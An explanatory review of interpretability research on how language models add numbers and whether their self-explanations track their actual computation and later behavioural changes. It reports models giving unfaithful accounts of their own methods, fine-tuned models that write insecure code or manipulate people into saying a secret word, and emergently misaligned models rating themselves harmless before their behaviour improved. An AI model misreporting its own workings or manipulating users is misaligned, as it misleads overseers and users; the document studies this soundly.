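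These two paths wouldn't be enough for a longer sum. For 614 + 438 + 683, an estimate of about 1,700 and a final 5 would leave several possible answers, including 1,695, 1,705 and 1,735, so the model would need another way to find the tens digit. The case is evidence of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and the model may add longer ones differently.

### What the trace can and can't show

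The basic units of a network, its *neurons*, are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the first one's computation using different units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each of these units, or *features*, tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers then calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones and drew this as an *attribution graph*, with features as points and contributions as lines. A full graph has millions of lines, so they kept only the part that accounted for most of the computation.

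The graph is a simplified copy of the model. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret, and pruning removes more. A weak path for carrying digits could be hidden in the error terms or among the pruned parts.

Researchers can check a graph by interfering with the model. In a medical example from the same research, the graph suggested that Claude had inferred preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, from a patient's symptoms before choosing which symptom to ask about next. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's first choice changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. Such a check can show that a feature matters, but it can't rule out influences outside the graph. The evidence that the two paths contribute to the answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model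 never carries a digit.

If we accept the graph as the test, Claude's account of carrying isn't a *faithful explanation*, meaning one that matches what produced the answer. It is less clear why the model gave that account. Explanations of carrying are so common in training text that the model would probably give one whatever procedure it used. The question is also ambiguous, because it could be asking for a method that works or for the one the model used. A teacher asked how she got 95 will usually show the pupil how to work it out, even if she remembered the answer.

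### Heuristics, rotations and digits

Other researchers have studied addition in models whose weights anyone can download, and they describe it quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern. One neuron might respond to results between 200 and 290, and another to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Together, such patterns can give an exact answer. For 36 + 59, it would be enough to know that the result is in the nineties, odd and divisible by 5.

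Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that models add by rotation. In their account, a model represents a number partly by its position on several circles, each of which repeats after a fixed period:

angle of a number = 360° × number ÷ period

The model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a circle with a period of 10, 36 is six-tenths of a turn and 59 is nine-tenths. Their sum is one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On a circle with a period of 100, the sum is 95 hundredths of a turn. This second circle gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. The first circle gives only the last digit, but it puts neighbouring digits 36 degrees apart. Using both is much like combining a rough total with a last digit.

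Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Feucht's team had expected it to use a circle with twelve positions, which would have made the conversion unnecessary, but it used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

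Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model three-digit sums without carries and picked out the neurons whose activity depended most on the digits in one place. Then they copied the activity of one group from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the activity of the ones group from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 573. The answer changed as predicted in 51% of cases for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

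This looks more like column addition than the other accounts do, but in column addition the ones column also produces the carry, and here it doesn't seem to. Baeumel and colleagues copied the ones group from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12, into a sum whose answer was 578. A carry would have changed the answer to 582, but the model mostly shifted towards 572. They concluded that another part of the network probably handles carries. However, they had chosen the neurons using only sums without carries, so they could easily have missed neurons that pass on a carry.

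### Looking for the carry

In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), Wen, Zhu and colleagues looked for carries inside Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model while it added three ten-digit numbers. Qwen writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, the reverse of the order taught in school, so it has to account for the carry into each column before it has written any digits to the right of that column.

A probe on the last layer identified the incoming carry 96.84% of the time. Wen and colleagues argue that the model doesn't calculate this carry as a whole number. They think it estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and then rounds it down:

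carry potential = total of the next column ÷ 10 + total of the column after that ÷ 100 + …

For the hundreds column of 614 + 438 + 683, the tens digits total 12 and the ones digits total 15. The carry potential is 1.2 + 0.15 = 1.35, so the carry is 1.

If the estimate is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when the carry potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues write the chance of an error as

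P(error) = Q(d ÷ σ) + Q((1 − d) ÷ σ)

Here d is the part of the carry potential after the decimal point, σ is the amount of noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The best fit was σ = 0.05. With that much noise, a carry potential of 1.35 would almost never cause an error, while a carry potential of 0.98 would do so about a third of the time. The model's errors did cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number, and the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in its error rate.

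Someone who adds column by column could produce a similar pattern. For 614 + 438 + 646, the ones come to 18, and the carried 1 brings the tens to 9. If she carries 2 by mistake, the tens come to 10 and the hundreds digit is also wrong. A carrying mistake in the ones changes the hundreds digit only when the tens total is close to the next multiple of 10, so these errors would also cluster near whole numbers.

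Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's activations from the region for "4, with a carry of 1" towards the region for "5, with a carry of 2", and the digit changed from 4 to 5. This is weak evidence that the model used a carry to reach its answer, because they intervened in the last layer, where the network has almost finished choosing its digit, and the direction of the push combined the carry with the digit.

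Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found stronger evidence in a much smaller network, which they trained only to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. Their best run with a space between the digits answered 89% of problems correctly, compared with 1% for the one run they tried without spaces. The network stored information about the carry in the space before each digit, with carries arranged by size around a ring. The researchers copied this information from problems with a carry of 5 into problems with a carry of 10. For one of the middle digits, the answer changed as predicted in 46% of cases when they copied it after the third of the network's six layers, and in 84% after the fifth.

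Their method can't separate the carry from the column total that includes it. Still, this network, like the one Bai and colleagues studied, shows that a transformer can learn something close to carrying. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models don't do this because their training data never required it. That is plausible, though their experiment doesn't test it.

### Where the accounts conflict

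| Model | Sums tested | Proposed procedure | What happens to the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-digit numbers | A rough total combined with a last digit | The rough total does its job |
| Llama 3 8B | Three-digit numbers, mostly without carries | Separate neurons for each digit | Apparently handled elsewhere |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours | Rotation around several circles | No separate step needed |
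| Qwen3-4B | Three ten-digit numbers | Column totals plus an estimate of the carry | Estimated, then rounded down |

These accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every result with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 looks like an isolated heuristic, but we would also expect to find one in a model that uses a circle with a period of 5. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in their ones group that responded to even results and one in their hundreds group that responded to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit addition, but they base this on a small number of neurons that they judged by eye.

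Some differences come from how models write numbers. The Llama models write a three-digit number as a single token, so they have to work out all its digits at once. Google's Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues examined it as it was about to write the hundreds digit, and found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the ones. They think the tens group checks for a carry. A model that looks only one column ahead would have trouble with 248 + 354, because the hundreds add up to 5 and the tens to 9, and the first digit becomes 6 only because of a carry from the ones.

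The accounts of the two Llama models are harder to reconcile. Feucht and colleagues found an addition mechanism of 28 neurons in one layer, whereas the groups Baeumel and colleagues identified contained an average of about 60% of the neurons in each layer they examined. The models are closely related, so the difference probably comes from the tasks and methods. Many neurons may respond to a digit even though the model could add without them.

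None of these procedures is the textbook one. The digit-by-digit account comes closest, but in it the model works on the columns in parallel and doesn't seem to get its carries from the ones column.

### One model before and after further training

These experiments each examine a model at one point in its training, so they can't show whether its procedure changed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. After pretraining, the model learned from example answers, then learned to prefer better answers to worse ones. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a computer could check.

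Dalton tested all three versions on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, asking for either the answer alone or written steps followed by the answer. The table compares the first and last versions. The accuracy figures cover the 290 problems on which both versions finished their responses in both conditions.

| Measure | After the first stage | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when giving only the answer | 86.6% | 86.9% |
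| Accuracy with written steps | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy of a probe for the incoming carry | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Answers that changed as predicted after a learned intervention on the carry | 1.6% | 12.5% |

The probe read activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Its accuracy was about the same for both versions and clearly better than the 57.3% it could have reached by always choosing the more common case. But that doesn't show that the model had calculated the carry, because the probe may have been reading the size of the digits. With random digits, someone who saw only one of the two digits to the right and guessed a carry whenever it was 5 or more would be right about 75% of the time.

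Dalton then tried to change the carry alone. In the most elaborate method, Dalton used 1,024 pairs of problems to search for the part of the activations that held the carry, then swapped that part between new pairs. A successful swap would have changed only one digit of the model's answer. This happened for one of 64 pairs in the first version and eight of 64 in the last. Copying whole activations just before the model worked on the column never produced the predicted answer. Pushing the activations in the direction found by the probe had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.

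Dalton points out that these failures don't show that the model has no carry. The model may spread the carry over more positions and layers than the interventions covered, or represent it in a form they couldn't isolate. If it holds several copies, swapping only one would leave the others to produce the original answer. Or the model may get its answers without anything that corresponds to a carry. The success of Satariyan and colleagues suggests that interventions can work when a network stores the carry in one place, although their network was tiny and had a convenient place to store it.

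The increase from one pair to eight doesn't show that later training created a carry either. Both rates are low, and Dalton's other interventions showed no sign that the two versions represented carries differently.

### When the model writes out the carrying

The written steps are mostly textbook arithmetic, with lines such as "Write down 0, carry over 1". They raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in the last version and 2.4 in the first, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

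There is better evidence that the last version wrote more useful steps. Dalton gave each version's steps to all three versions and asked for the answer. All three did best with the last version's steps. The first version, for example, got 96 of 100 two- and four-digit sums right with these steps, and 89 with its own. It had got 99 right without any steps, so for sums of this size, writing out steps mainly gave it a chance to make a mistake.

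The steps influenced the answers. Both the first and last versions could answer ten sums correctly without steps, but the first version had written steps for them that led to wrong answers. When Dalton supplied these faulty steps, the first version gave the wrong answer all ten times and the last version seven times.

In another test, Dalton prevented the models from attending to the two lines in which a carry was produced and then used. The last version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when two random lines were hidden. Hiding only the line that used the carry lowered accuracy little more than hiding a random line, presumably because the model could find the carry in the line before. The first version also became much less accurate when both lines were hidden. Hiding both lines also affected other digits and sometimes kept the models from finishing, so losing the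 carry may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

These results provide little evidence that Olmo drifted from the textbook method during these stages. Its internal procedure showed no clear change, and its written carrying seems to have become more useful. But Dalton never established what the internal procedure was, so it could have changed without the experiments detecting it. Dalton also first measured Olmo after it had been trained on a great deal of arithmetic in pretraining and more in the first stage, so the comparison would miss any earlier change.

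### Did the models abandon carrying, or never adopt it?

Nobody has found evidence that Claude, Llama, Qwen or Olmo ever used the textbook method when giving only an answer. The case that they never used it is indirect, but considerably stronger than the case that they once used it and then stopped.

A model that answers immediately can't add in the order taught at school, from right to left, because it must produce either the whole number at once or the leftmost digit first. Its training also rewards it for predicting the right digits, whatever procedure it uses. Models learn their own strategies during training, according to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research on Claude.

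Research on earlier stages of training also gives reason to doubt that models start with the textbook method. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which small networks first memorised their training examples and only later developed a general procedure. In Logan's theory, people do the reverse, moving from a general method to remembered answers. If large models learn addition as these small networks learned their tasks, Claude would probably have relied more on memorised sums earlier in its training, and we wouldn't expect to find it carrying digits at that stage.

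Olmo's mistakes don't look like those of someone adding in columns either. Its last version got 85.9% of ordinary sums right, but only 56.9% when it had to write the answer starting with the ones, as column addition does. All three versions did worst on sums that looked as if they would have a long chain of carries but didn't, and best on sums where a carry passed through every column. A pupil adding in columns would have no reason to find the misleading sums especially hard. But the lower score on reversed answers may be because writing a number backwards is an unusual request, and the sums with a carry in every column may have been easier because a sum such as 9999 + 1 is easy to recognise.

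Memory may also account for some of the answers. Dalton found 76 of 98 two-digit test sums in Olmo's later training data, but only one of the 98 four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones. A model that remembers the answer to a two-digit sum can give it without ever having needed a method for adding.

The main counterargument is that models do carry digits when they write out their working. Training on written steps could teach a model to carry digits in writing and later to answer without writing, as a model learned to do when Deng and colleagues deleted the steps. If its internal procedure then changed, that would be drift. Ordinary training might do something similar without anyone intending it. To test this, researchers would have to trace the same sums in many copies of a model saved during pretraining, starting before it could add reliably.

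For now, Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 most resembles the reasoning of Anderson's geometry students, who could have recited the textbook's rules but had never checked their conditions. It differs from the reports of Siegler and Stern's children, who wrongly said they had calculated an answer but really had been calculating a few problems earlier.

### Two abilities that nobody has joined up

Queloz and Beckmann use the term *polyphony* for the way many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a model's answers, and the two paths to 95 are one of their examples. They would therefore object to the assumption that a model has one method of adding. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each day a new panel reads the notes on a table, adds its own and leaves, and on the last day the jury has to return a single verdict. The panels correspond to the network's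 layers and the notes to its features.

They argue that when a person explains something well, we can usually infer that she can also do it, because the two abilities tend to go together. In a language model, they may depend on different mechanisms. On this reading, Claude really can both add and explain carrying, but its explanation doesn't draw on the mechanism that did the adding. This is a milder claim than that of Zhang, who treats a model's explanations as a sign of comprehension without competence.

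There is good evidence that models have several mechanisms for one task. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own, and found several sets with little overlap. The experiment only looked at ways of doing a task, so it doesn't show that models use separate mechanisms to do a task and to explain it. The case of 36 + 59 suggests that they do, but doesn't establish it.

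The contrast with people is also less sharp than Queloz and Beckmann make it. They accept that the brain does many things at once, and claim only that human abilities go together reliably enough for everyday purposes. But skilled typists who nearly always hit the right key mislabelled much of a blank keyboard.

If the polyphony account is right, a model could drift without losing any of its methods. Further training might strengthen a path that estimates the total and weaken one that carries, much as ACT-R gradually comes to select a compiled rule more often over the rule it came from. Dalton's experiments tested whether a carry controlled the answer, and a carry that was only one of several influences could have failed that test both before and after training. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to measure how much each path contributes to the same sums at each stage.

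## Whether a model's explanations follow changes in its behaviour

If further training changes how a model answers, an explanation of its behaviour may stop being true. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* describes this as an obstacle to training models to explain themselves. Researchers observe a model's behaviour, write explanations that fit, and train the model on them, but that training can change the behaviour and make the explanations out of date. Researchers could keep writing new ones, or use the old ones and hope that the behaviour doesn't shift too far.

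In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour. A model that learned only to repeat these explanations would keep describing that behaviour, much as the children in Siegler and Stern's study kept saying that they had calculated. Under some conditions, though, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

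### One question with a hint

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Guo and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and asked again. They compared the two answers to see whether the hint had made a difference. They then trained the model to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and what the answer would be without it.

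Suppose that the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, but that after training it answers B either way.

| Model | Answer with "Hint: A" | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | Removing the hint would change the answer to B |
| After training | B | B | Removing the hint would leave the answer at B |

All the explanations in the training data describe the original model. If the trained model's explanation is that its answer would change to B, that matches what the original did, whereas an explanation that its answer would stay at B matches what the trained model does now. The researchers trained the model on nine-tenths of 14,042 questions and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the explanation for a particular question.

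Training tried to reduce

loss = −log P(explanation of the original's behaviour | question about the hint) + λ × KL(original's answers ‖ current answers)

The part before the plus sign trains the model on the explanations. The rest is a *behavioural regularizer*, which penalises the model for answering the multiple-choice questions differently from the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With only two possible answers, it is

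KL = p_A × log(p_A ÷ q_A) + p_B × log(p_B ÷ q_B)

where p stands for the original model's probabilities and q for the current ones. If the original gave A a probability of 0.8 and the current model gives it 0.5, KL is about 0.19. If nothing has changed, it is zero. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. Guo and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0, which removes the regularizer.

### Old behaviour or new

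The regularizer reduced the shift in behaviour but didn't prevent it. By the end of training, the regularized model matched the original model's answers both with and without the hint on about 86% of questions, compared with about 54% for the unregularized model.

When a model's behaviour hasn't changed, the same explanation fits both the old and new versions, so the informative questions are those where the old and new behaviour need different explanations. Guo and colleagues examined such questions in three tasks, training a separate model for each.

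| Task | What the model had to explain | Explanations that fitted current behaviour, where the two differed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The effect of a hint | 79% |
| Judging people in stories from Reddit | The effect of instructions that framed the story | 82% |
| Answering or refusing requests | The effect of a stated role for the user, such as teacher | 63% |

Without the regularizer, the explanations instead fitted the old behaviour better than the new. So the pattern described at the start of this section, in which behaviour changes but explanations don't, does occur in language models, and a change in training was enough to produce or remove it.

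To check whether the regularized model's new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the regularized model's behaviour and explanations. This outside explainer was right about the regularized model on 78.5% of the hint questions, the same rate at which the regularized model had been right about the original. The regularized model was right about itself on 88%, so it had an advantage in explaining its own behaviour that another model didn't get from the same kind of training.

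It is harder to tell whether the explanation changed to match the behaviour or the behaviour changed to match the explanation. If the model learned a slightly wrong explanation for some kinds of question, its answers might have shifted to fit it. The experiments with additional training data, described below, deal with this problem better.

The weakest result, for refusals, is not far above 50%. Refusals are also the hardest task, because another model has to judge from a free-form reply whether Qwen refused. Guo and colleagues also found the effect for hints in four models besides Qwen3-8B, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

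### Do answering and explaining share a mechanism?

Unlike Zhang, Guo and colleagues changed a model's activations to find out whether it uses the same ones to answer and to explain, though they used hints instead of arithmetic. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing it would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one question into the other, one layer and position at a time, and did the same with the matching requests for an explanation. For each copy, they measured

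effect = (score after copying − score before) ÷ (score on the source question − score before)

The score is the number the network gives a possible output before converting it into a probability. An effect of 0 means copying did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the output became what it would have been on the source question.

If a model uses the same activations to answer and to explain, copied activations that shift its answer should also shift its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the regularized model, 0.527 in the unregularized model and about 0.20 in the original. All three models received the same text, so the regularized model's high correlation can't come only from the wording that the two requests share.

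This is good evidence that the regularized model's explanations depend on much of the same processing as its answers. The evidence is less clear for the answer without the hint, which is the one the explanation has to state. When Guo and colleagues compared the explanations with that answer, they found a link when they copied in one direction but not in the other, and they can't explain the difference.

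### When explanations keep up

Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's explanations follow its behaviour if the explanations it trains on stay mostly true of it throughout training. The regularizer would help by keeping the model close to the one the explanations describe. A very weak regularizer (λ of about 0.005) was enough to produce the effect, and at about the same value the model's behaviour began to stay much closer to the original.

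In a more direct test, the researchers rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen fraction matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. When at least 70% matched, the model explained its current behaviour better than it explained the original model's. When 60% or fewer matched, it became bad at explaining either. Its answers differed from the original model's by about the same amount in every case, so the change in its ability to explain must have come from the training explanations.

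The 70% figure isn't a general threshold, though. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour, while the regularizer kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of questions. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The two experiments differed in *learning rate*, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights. The researchers used five times their usual rate in the test with rewritten explanations because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual rate.

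The learning rate also produced the clearest evidence against their hypothesis. A higher rate moves the model further from the original and makes the old explanations less true of it, so the advantage of explanations of current behaviour should shrink. Across six learning rates, that advantage was largest at the highest rates and absent at the lowest. This is partly because both kinds of explanation became less accurate at high rates, and those of the old behaviour got worse faster. A large advantage therefore doesn't mean that the model explains itself especially well.

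Guo and colleagues say this result is a problem for their account. They speculate that large adjustments push the model to explain its answers with the same mechanism that produces them. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, even though the model's behaviour still changed. Their experiments show that explanations can follow changes in behaviour, but nobody can yet reliably predict when they will.

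### New answers without new explanations

To test whether explanations follow behaviour that changes for an unrelated reason, Guo and colleagues mixed the hint explanations with nonsense questions, such as which label an invented classification scheme gives to an invented crystal. They trained the model on answers to these questions, but not on explanations of how a hint would affect those answers.

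Afterwards the model could say what it would answer without the hint on 90.5% of the nonsense questions from training, and on 79.8% of new ones. A model that had learned the hint explanations but not the nonsense answers could predict these answers no better than chance, and common sense doesn't help in guessing them. The new behaviour came entirely from the answers, so this is the best evidence that the explanations followed the behaviour rather than the reverse.

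The model may have done this by answering the question again while ignoring the hint. Skilled typists do something similar when they type two letters to find out where the keys are. This method would keep working however much the model's behaviour changed, because it doesn't rely on a stored description of that behaviour. But it would show the model only the answer it would reach, with no record of how it got there.

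The researchers then used more realistic additional training. For the hint task, they added either real conversations with users or warm and sympathetic replies, which make models more likely to agree with the user. For the refusal task, they added either general web text or examples of blunt refusals. In all four cases, the model's explanations fitted its changed behaviour better than they fitted the original model's behaviour. The model also explained its changed behaviour better than a model without the additional training did.

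Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had reported something similar in *Looking Inward*. They trained each model to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations, and the predictions changed when the model's behaviour changed.

All these models were specially trained to describe themselves. When Guo and colleagues instead gave the original Qwen a few examples in the prompt, it explained itself correctly only 14% to 18% of the time. Their results therefore give little reason to expect an ordinary model's explanations to follow changes in its behaviour. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on one kind of explanation, so a model that can report the effect of a hint may not be able to report anything else.

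### Models that report their own tendencies

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of particular behaviours, with no descriptions of them, and found that the models could then describe what they had learned. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

In one experiment, a model learned to prefer gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, and the researchers then asked whether it preferred risk or safety. In another, a model learned to write insecure code, and they asked whether its code was secure. In the third, a model learned to manoeuvre people into saying a secret word, and they asked for the word. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained only a very small addition to one layer, 100% of the reports about risk were still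 correct, as were 85% of those about code. For the secret words "ring" and "spring", 66% and 56% of the reports were correct.

Adding one fixed set of numbers, known as a *steering vector*, to the model's activations produced almost the same reports without any fine-tuning. The vector for risk produced the right report about risk every time. But when it was applied to the model for insecure code, at most 22% of the reports about code were correct. When the vector for insecure code was applied to the model for risk, at most 11% of the reports about risk were correct. The models apparently hadn't acquired a general ability to describe themselves.

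A steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't be the result of a model inspecting a particular choice. It may make the model favour risk in everything it writes, including when it chooses between gambles and when it describes itself. The self-description would then be true because it has the same cause as the behaviour. For something as simple as a taste for risk, this shared cause is enough to make the two change together.

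Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked models' reports about themselves as training introduced a harmful tendency and then removed it. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, and then on the correct answers. They trained other versions on insecure code and then on secure code. At each stage, they scored the harmfulness of the models' replies from 0 to 1 and asked the models to rate themselves.

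Across 15 models, measured harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The trivia models' average harmfulness rose from 0.07 before fine-tuning to 0.71 after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then fell to 0.43 after fine-tuning on correct ones. Their self-ratings, on a similar scale, rose from about 0.04 to 0.62, then fell to 0.14.

In the last step, the largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18, so the two smaller ones must have remained at about 0.55 on average. Yet the smaller models' self-ratings had dropped much further, so they were describing themselves as harmless again before their behaviour had caught up. The two scales aren't quite comparable, because the harmfulness score counted only the worst of ten replies, but the same scoring had given the models only 0.07 before fine-tuning.

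The self-ratings in the middle stage could also be high because the models had learned to give wrong answers, and calling themselves evil was a wrong answer. This explanation is less plausible for the models trained on insecure code, and their self-ratings did rise less, to 0.36.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more precise reports. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make 100 kinds of decision for fictional people. Each decision was between two options that differed in five attributes, such as natural light and quiet surroundings for a flat. The researchers chose at random how much each attribute should count, and the training data contained only the resulting choices.

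They estimated the weights that the models had learned by logistic regression, which assumes that

P(choosing the first option) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D)), with D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅

Each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The researchers then asked the models for the weights without showing them any of their choices. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people want in a flat can't explain the result.

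Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for some of the decisions. The correlations on the remaining decisions rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80. The training also helped with 100 new decisions for which the researchers hadn't instilled any weights, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation on these rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

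The result for new decisions makes it less likely that the models could report only what fine-tuning had taught them. But the control was weaker, because the models chose cereals according to their general beliefs about Jean Valjean and could have used the same beliefs to report the weights. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may have created a separate disposition to report the right weights, without the model examining how it chooses. If so, later training might change the choices without updating the reports, but they didn't test this.

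### Explaining what happens inside

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to get models to describe their internal workings. One task was to say what a feature responds to. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names". Another was to predict the result of an intervention. A model might continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and it had to predict whether its answer would change if the researchers replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation for "Rome is the capital of". A third task used hints, as did the later experiments of Guo and colleagues.

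One study compared a model trained to explain its own workings with a different model trained to explain the first model's workings. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct explanations for Qwen3-8B.

| Model giving the explanation | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

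Qwen was clearly better than Llama at explaining Qwen. The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half.

When models described features, the advantage wasn't limited to a model describing its own. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features and Qwen scored 70.3 on the same features, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. Li and colleagues think the advantage depends on how similar the two models' activations are. A control that gave each new feature the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so the models had learned more than a list of descriptions.

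Li and colleagues trained one copy of the model to explain another, unchanged copy and marked the explanations against the unchanged copy, so the model was "explaining itself" only in a loose sense. They used no behavioural regularizer. Under similar conditions, Guo and colleagues found that a model explained its original version better than it explained itself. The explanations from the trained Qwen in the table may therefore be more accurate about Qwen before the training than after it.

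### What influenced an answer, and how the model worked it out

Most of these experiments test whether a model can identify which parts of the input affected its answer, or describe what it tends to do. A model could pass such a test without being able to describe the steps it took.

In the earlier sum, 36 + 59, changing 59 to 58 lowers the answer by one, whether a model carries the 1 or combines a rough total with a last digit. If two procedures always give the same answer, any change in the input affects both answers in the same way. A model could therefore predict the effect of changing any digit, and count as faithful by Guo and colleagues' test, even if it describes the school method for a calculation that it did another way.

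The test is more useful when drift consists of ignoring something the taught method checks. Once Haider and Frensch's students had stopped looking at the extra letters, a mistake in those letters no longer changed their answer. A model that could correctly report that such mistakes no longer changed its answer would reveal that it had dropped a check, even if it didn't describe its steps.

Mistakes can also distinguish procedures that usually give the same answer. A model that relies on a rough total should go wrong when its estimate is too far off, while one that adds in columns should go wrong when it loses a carry. So if a model could predict which sums it will get wrong, its predictions would be evidence about its procedure, though not decisive evidence, since different procedures can produce similar mistakes, as they could in Qwen's addition of ten-digit numbers.

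Plunkett and colleagues estimated the decision weights from the models' choices, so the weights don't necessarily describe the procedure a model used. A model might multiply each difference by a weight and add up the results, as the formula does, or it might recall similar choices from its training and copy them. Either procedure could produce the same estimated weights, and a model's report of those weights would be correct in both cases.

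Predicting the result of an intervention comes closest to explaining steps. For example, if researchers replaced the carry in one sum with the carry from another, a model that carries should be able to predict how its answer would change. Li and colleagues' models made similar predictions about capital cities, with moderate accuracy. The researchers did not ask the models to describe a whole procedure, which takes more than predicting the effect of one change.

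To train or test explanations of a model's steps, researchers also need to know what the steps are. They can test the effect of a hint by removing it, but they disagree about how several models do addition, and Dalton couldn't establish how Olmo does it even after many interventions.
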